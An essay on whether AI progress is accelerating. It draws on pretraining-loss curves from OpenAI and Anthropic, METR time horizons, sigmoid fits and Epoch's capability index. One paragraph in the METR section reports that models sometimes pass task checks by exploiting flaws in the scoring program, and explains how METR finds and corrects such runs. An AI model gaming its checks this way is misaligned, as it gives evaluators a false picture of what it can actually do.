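Here $L$ is the pretraining loss and $C$ is training compute. $L_{min}$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable. The rest, $(C_0/C)^a$, is the reducible loss. The constant $C_0$ sets its size, and the exponent $a$ determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The image-recognition charts of 2017 implied the same power law without the $L_{min}$ term.

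Take $a = 0.05$, which is about what the 2020 work found for language models. Fourfold compute then multiplies the reducible loss by

$$4^{-0.05} \approx 0.933$$

which is a cut of about 7%. To halve the reducible loss, a developer needs $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times as much compute, or about a million times. At fourfold growth a year, that takes ten years.

| Years | Compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
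| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.50 |

Better methods make the reducible loss halve sooner. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the reducible loss falls by about 12% a year and halves in 5.6 years. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold efficiency gain, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the reducible loss halves in 4.4 years.

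The reducible loss in this example also changes exponentially in the strict sense, since it shrinks by the same percentage every year. But it takes a decade to halve while its input grows a millionfold, and most people mean something faster when they call progress exponential, so this measure gives the sceptics some support.

A small drop in loss can still reflect a large change in what a model can do, because loss is an average over every word, and most words are easy to predict. Suppose that one word in a hundred depends on following an argument, and that an early model gives the right word a probability of 0.7% in those places, while a later model gives it 90%. Scores on a test of following arguments would jump, but this improvement would lower the average loss by only about 0.05, or a few per cent.

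This is why scores on a single test often follow a sigmoid as compute grows. They stay near chance for a long time, climb quickly, and flatten once the model has mastered the material. How long scores take to climb depends on the test's content, so the scaling law alone doesn't predict when particular useful abilities will arrive.

The law also relates loss to compute, not to time. If AI systems started to invent better training methods, effective compute would grow faster and loss would move down the same curve sooner, so a smooth scaling law is compatible with a loop. Any evidence of a loop in loss has to come from charts with dates, and until November 2026 the leading companies had published very few.

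### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal figures on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a model that predicts a text well needs less information to store it. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

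The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word, averaged over every position in a text. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would score 0.69.

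OpenAI scored 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 in late 2026, which means the probability a model gives to the right answer for a typical token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 37% to about 45%. This gain multiplies across tokens, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.8 gives the actual text about 180 million times the probability that a model at 0.99 does. This doesn't make the newer model 180 million times as useful, since a programmer can usually write the same function in many acceptable ways.

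Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's latest internal model.

The figure of seven depends heavily on one early drop in loss. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 0.904, so by then loss had fallen by almost 0.09. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. Nearly all of the fall before 2026 therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception at about 0.876, but the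 releases that followed it scored worse.

So the early line averages a steep drop with a long flat stretch. Without GPT-3.5, the early slope would be much closer to zero and the multiple much larger than seven. If the slope were 0.01 a year, for example, the multiple would be about 16. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and loss fell faster between those dates than it did in 2026. Release dates are a crude guide to when the research happened, but the recent rate may not be unprecedented even for OpenAI. METR's own range is also wide. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives it as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

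### Why the curve might have steepened

Part of the shape could be an artefact of measurement, a worry Ord has raised, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out set is small. OpenAI also changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If an older model splits a file into 1,000 tokens at an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. An equally good newer model that splits the file into 950 tokens has an average loss of about 0.95, so it looks worse. An uncorrected change would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

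Critics have also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at much else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against this. He measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. Open models may differ from OpenAI's, but the choice of code now looks like a minor problem.

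A more serious alternative explanation is a backlog. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research at once, then used computing power that it had not yet put into pretraining. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, which is consistent with the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2. Although gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, gw calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

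The scaling law allows a rough check. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall each year by about

$$a\,(L - L_{min})\,\ln G$$

where $G$ is the yearly growth factor. Take $a = 0.05$, a loss of 0.9 and twelvefold growth. With $L_{min} = 0$, loss should fall by about 0.11 a year. With $L_{min} = 0.5$, it should fall by about 0.05. METR's early slope of 0.022 is well below both figures, and its recent slope of 0.156 is above both. From GPT-3.5 to late 2026 as a whole, loss fell by about 0.05 a year. That is the pattern one would expect if OpenAI fell behind the trend and then caught up.

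This check depends on the exponent, which may not be 0.05 for OpenAI's code, and on $L_{min}$, which is unknown. It does show that the flat years need an explanation as much as the steep year does, and the claim that AI started to speed up research in 2026 explains only the steep year.

If the faster fall in loss comes from a backlog, the curve should become shallower once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare computing power. That had not happened by November, when the unreleased internal model's loss was well below GPT-6.2's. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, the backlog will be a poor explanation and faster research a better one.

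### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's loss curve is a useful comparison because a stall at OpenAI shouldn't affect it. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss on 4 December, in reply to Pachocki. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels aren't comparable, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that the slopes are.

In METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that some of the difference may come from the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports the backlog explanation for part of OpenAI's break, since Anthropic had no long flat stretch and its trend changed less.

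But even a gentler bend needs an explanation other than OpenAI's troubles. Anthropic may have increased its compute faster than before or made some lucky discoveries. AI may also have helped with the research, which would fit METR's separate finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Loss curves alone can't distinguish these causes, because money, human ideas and AI's ideas all lower loss in the same way. Raschka has asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least show how much of the steepening came from larger training runs and how much from methods.

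### Ability that loss doesn't measure

Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. This is Kaplan's main objection to using it as a limit on development, although he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The table below, from oaoage, compares loss with AECI, the capability index in Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
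|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to work through a problem at length before answering. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either reasoning model but scored below both. There was a smaller rise at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

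From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining, hardly improved at predicting code. Its finished models improved a great deal over the same period, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Someone looking only at the loss curve would have wrongly concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement in open models is not explained by lower loss. He fit a linear model to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the improvement came without any change in loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether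 the result applies to closed models.

Loss can also be high for reasons unrelated to ability. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that developers could shift the loss through the training recipe or the format of the evaluation.

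The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on 5 December that this could be because models also differ in how well they use many tokens of output, Techkoll reports. A base model's loss reflects how well it predicts one token at a time, but a benchmark result may depend on thousands of tokens of working, in which a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. If OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of long outputs before 2026 and their prediction afterwards, the capability indexes could climb steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped.

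The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits the o1 and o3 figures well. If correct, it would also weaken the case that the steep loss curve is a sign of recursive self-improvement, because a company that moves effort from one stage of training to another changes the shape of its loss curve without necessarily improving faster overall.

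### The argument from rising costs

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI progress has become more expensive. If Good was right, a sceptic might expect it to get cheaper as AI takes over the work. El Louadi reports that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns to money and other resources that people control, which he says refutes the core of Good's argument.

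The problem is the choice of test. The highest honest score on MMLU is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It gives these scores:

| Model | Year | MMLU score | Points below 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | 49.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 2.8 |

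GPT-4o's score left only about four points to gain, so another 16-point year was impossible. In each of the last two years in the table, the distance to the ceiling shrank by 35%, although the yearly gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.5. Between 2020 and 2023 the distance had shrunk by about half each year on average, so progress slowed somewhat even on this scale, but far less than a fall from 16.1 points to 3.6 suggests. The exact percentages depend on where one puts the ceiling. On measures with more room for improvement, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three cases out of four.

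El Louadi's other chart shows loss falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025 without accelerating, which he treats as evidence that AI wasn't improving itself. He predicted these losses by applying a scaling law to the growth of training compute; they were not measured. The line is smooth because the inputs are smooth, and it would have stayed smooth even if AI systems had been inventing better training methods all along. By contrast, OpenAI's measured losses, published a year later, show a long flat stretch and then a steep fall.

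The claim that each improvement costs more applies to the next step at the frontier. The scaling law implies this, since with $a = 0.05$ each halving of the reducible loss takes about a million times more compute than the one before. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, however, has fallen fast. If efficiency had tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, matching a 2020 model in 2025 would have taken 1/243 as much compute, and cheaper hardware would have lowered the cost further.

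Rising costs at the frontier count against Good's word "unquestionably", but they don't refute his argument, because his loop only requires the machines' contribution to grow fast enough to cover those costs. Total spending is a poor guide to whether that is happening, and it would probably rise in a successful loop too, since investors would want a share of the returns.

El Louadi's claim about who was responsible for progress up to 2025 is better supported. People raised the money, chose the methods and built the hardware. Kaplan's remarks complicate only the idea that companies' progress came mainly from spending on larger training runs, since better algorithms contributed more at Anthropic. Researchers found those algorithms by running experiments, and both the researchers and the experiments cost money. To learn whether AI is taking over that work, we would need to know how much human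 effort and computing power went into each gain in efficiency, and published loss curves and spending totals don't include those figures.

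## Evidence from capability measurements

If AI systems were taking over AI research, their abilities should eventually improve faster. Tests of finished models can show whether this has happened, but not why. In METR's tests, the length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this growth might already be levelling off, but later models soon passed the ceiling that their simplest curve implied. However, the published doubling times have not shrunk steadily, as they would in super-exponential growth, and most of METR's tasks are the kind that models do best.

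### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to its page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and a program checks their work. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. The shortest tasks are as simple as looking up a fact. One of the longer ones, speeding up a Python program by running it on graphics chips, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

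Each model then attempts every task six times, with software tools but no human help. METR ignores how long the model takes, which is usually much less than a person would need. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer, and a more capable model has a higher $\alpha$. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

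Take an imaginary model with $\alpha = 3.54$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Its 50% horizon is $2^{5.9}$, or about 60 minutes, and its chances on other tasks are:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 12 minutes. For real models too, the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

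A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of its attempts at one-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

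The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. On METR's current tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released 24 February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5 (released 7 August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. That is $\log_2(214/60) \approx 1.83$ doublings in 164 days, or one every 89 days. METR fits its line to many more models, so one unusual release has less effect on the result.

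### The doubling time since 2019

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the recent doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 fell well short of that.

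METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but the recent trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
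| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of about 196 days on the revised tasks still uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models, because METR did not retest those models.

The next releases matched or exceeded the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. If the horizon had grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes by doubling every 131 days, it would have been about 6 hours by then, or about 15 hours if it had doubled every 89 days. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

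| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
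| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |

### Whether growth has become super-exponential

The fall in doubling time from 196 to 131 to 89 days could reflect either super-exponential growth or a single change of pace, because the three periods overlap. If the horizon had doubled every 210 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days afterwards, a trend line starting in 2019 or 2023 would mix the two rates and give a doubling time between them.

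If there was a single change, the new doubling time should hold steady, whereas if growth is super-exponential, it should keep shrinking. The doubling time for late 2026 is about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is longer than the earlier 89 days. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so this doesn't show a slowdown, but it also doesn't support the idea that doubling times are still falling.

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, are an obvious possible cause of a change in the rate of progress in 2024. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September of that year, and developers then rapidly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives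 models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for that test. If the growth in reinforcement learning is the cause, some of the speed-up can happen only once, because a company can't raise reinforcement learning from 1% to half of its training compute twice.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which implies a doubling every 126 days, compared with 89 on the revised tasks. The revision made the trend steeper because it lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks these estimates changed because the revised set has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

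A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. So raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

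This makes the recent pace more impressive. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easy stretch in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the top of it in early 2025, so the fast doublings since then have all been in the harder range above it. Nguyen and Fithian's result concerns how to interpret the exponential growth in horizons, which they do not dispute.

Even true super-exponential growth in the time horizon wouldn't have to come from a feedback loop. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a task. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so its 50% horizon is about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps. If researchers lower the error rate by a quarter of a percentage point each year, the horizon grows like this:

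| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 50% horizon, in steps | 69 | 92 | 138 | 277 |

In this example, the horizon's yearly growth rate rises from 33% to 50% to 100%, and the horizon would become infinite in the fourth year, even though the error rate falls in a straight line and research has not sped up. Real tasks are less uniform, and people can recover from mistakes, as models increasingly can. But to count as evidence of recursive self-improvement, an upward bend in the horizon chart would need support from measures that don't accelerate when the error rate falls steadily.

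### How far to trust the horizons

METR's estimates for the strongest models rest on few tasks. The January set has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 also completed so much of the set that few tasks remained to show its limit. The top of its confidence interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

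Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and accounting for people who gave up or got the task wrong raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

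ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would bias the slope. If METR did this, the human times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, so METR would have underestimated the horizons of recent models and overestimated the doubling time.

A more basic problem is that people use the chart to predict when AI will replace office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes, but METR's tasks don't justify such predictions. Each task is self-contained, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. The people who set the times had no background in the project, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in a day. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the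 work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Models can also pass a check without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review, correcting the scores where needed. Missed cases affect the results most on long tasks, because there are only 31 of them. Cheating on three that a model would otherwise have failed would raise its success rate on long tasks by almost ten percentage points. Corrections can also understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly.

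Horizons inferred from benchmark scores differ most from horizons on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the inferred horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That would put the horizon on real work at OpenAI at about 12 minutes.

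The size of this gap depends heavily on how many real assignments are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a tenth are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the imaginary model with a one-hour horizon, that would cut the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 5. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach 80% on assignments of any length. So the comparison is good evidence that a horizon on METR's tasks doesn't apply to ordinary research work, but the factor of 33 could be far off.

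### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since moved towards longer and messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If a working week means 40 hours, models reached Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for the end of 2026 several weeks early.

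METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

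METR's staff design such tests professionally and are presumably hard to please, but their high standards also make the result informative, because the designers of the next AI system will need tests that satisfy people like them. Judging ideas is a large part of research, and neither of these tasks has an answer that a program can look up. Similarly, when Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, the models were better at coding than at choosing experiments.

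Sayash Kapoor, one of the critics who studied self-driving cars, called the more creative evaluations a welcome change and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. These tasks are too new to show a trend. Models may be improving at judgement as quickly as at coding, but from a lower starting point. METR has reported similar exponential trends in several fields where models have very different time horizons, but those fields also had answers that it could score.

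The update also includes the MCI, the METR capability index that showed no break when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster.

### The case for a sigmoid

The most direct challenge to METR's exponential came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's horizons for 15 models that had been state-of-the-art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

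$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

$h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. At the inflection point, the horizon is halfway to its ceiling and gaining the most minutes per day. After that the gains shrink. METR had argued that any inflection lay far in the future, but on Ge and colleagues' curve it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

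They also proposed a more detailed model, in which an AI model's horizon depends on the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. They showed mathematically that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially at first, slows as the components flatten one after another, and levels off once the last has passed its inflection point. On this view, a long exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs, each arriving before the previous one runs out, so extrapolating the trend means assuming that more will arrive.

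That argument is sound, and it applies to many technologies. The statistical evidence for a plateau is much weaker. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the curve and METR's horizons. The square root gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
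| Two abilities, both sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two abilities, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The simple sigmoid scores best partly because it is the only curve in the table fitted by minimising squared error on the raw scale. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. On the raw scale, a 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 1,024 to the squared errors, while predicting two minutes for a one-minute horizon, a 100% miss, adds 1. The handful of models from 2025 therefore determine which curve looks best.

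The bottom row of the table confirms that the fitting method matters. A model with two exponentials can reproduce a single exponential by setting the second one close to zero. If both models had minimised the same error, the two-exponential model's error could not have been larger. It is more than eight times as large, so the table can't be a fair comparison of shapes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile and that a plateau is plausible.

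The simple sigmoid also fits the early models badly in relative terms. METR originally measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the models on either side of the inflection date. Since a sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, the ceiling must be about 200 minutes. A sigmoid with that ceiling that also fits the 2025 models puts GPT-4's horizon at less than a minute, while METR had measured about five. An error of a few minutes has almost no effect on the fit when it is measured on the raw scale.

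### What later models did to the curves

In December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper came out, METR published a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, which is above the paper's 200-minute ceiling. The paper's data stopped one model earlier. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 went down to 110 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute the curve.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to ruling out a plateau. METR measured it on the revised tasks, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair ceiling on those tasks might be about 5.2 hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, and the central estimate is more than twice the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. A working week is about eight times the ceiling, and no plausible error in the human times would make a horizon that long consistent with a plateau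 at 5.2 hours.

The two-ability model's projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. The METR projection in that comparison used the old seven-month doubling time, which takes the time horizon from 50 minutes in February 2025 to a little over four hours in July 2026. Mythos Preview had already gone well beyond four hours in April 2026. The two-ability model's sigmoid therefore levelled off too low, and even the original exponential grew too slowly. Only the steeper trend since 2023 or 2024 has kept up with the models.

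None of this shows that growth will stay exponential. Long before its inflection point, a sigmoid with growth rate $k$ and inflection date $d_0$ is almost exactly

$$h(d) \approx \gamma\, e^{k(d - d_0)}$$

If we multiply the ceiling $\gamma$ by ten and move the inflection later by $(\ln 10)/k$, the early part of the curve stays the same. With a doubling time of 131 days, that delay is 435 days. Data from before either inflection therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 hours from one of 10,000 hours with the later inflection, or from no ceiling at all. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic trend, explaining that small changes in the early data would produce wildly different ceilings. New models can rule out low ceilings, as they did with the one at about three hours, but a higher ceiling always remains possible.

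### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons mostly cover software tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts these benchmarks into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Combining them is difficult because few models have been tested on all of them. The benchmarks used for old models are now too easy to be worth running, and old models would have scored zero on those used for new models.

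The index gets around this with a statistical method from educational testing, called item-response theory. It assumes that model $m$ has a single ability $C_m$, and that its score on benchmark $b$ is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores at once.

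Suppose $a_b = 1$ for two tests. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a middle model scores 88%, which puts the middle model two units ahead. On the hard one, the middle model scores 50% and a new model scores 88%, so the new model is two units ahead of the middle one. The new model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, although no test has included both models.

The scale of Epoch AI's capabilities index is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. As with an Elo rating, a linear rise in the index means exponential growth in the odds of success on a given benchmark, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that progress is merely linear.

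Independent data reproduce the ranking fairly well. *Messier* (2026) built a similar scale from a separate collection of results and compared its ranking of 74 models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation was about the same for programming and mathematics separately.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. To say that ability is accelerating, we would need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement. On this argument, neither hours of human work nor index points qualify. This is a good reason not to call growth in "intelligence" exponential, but it doesn't affect narrower claims,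 such as that models now complete software tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-4 could. Those claims may be enough to estimate how much research work AI can take over.

Both the index and the time horizon show progress speeding up around 2024. The best score on the index has risen roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. The two models that define the scale came out 413 days apart, so the best score rose by about 18 points a year between their releases.

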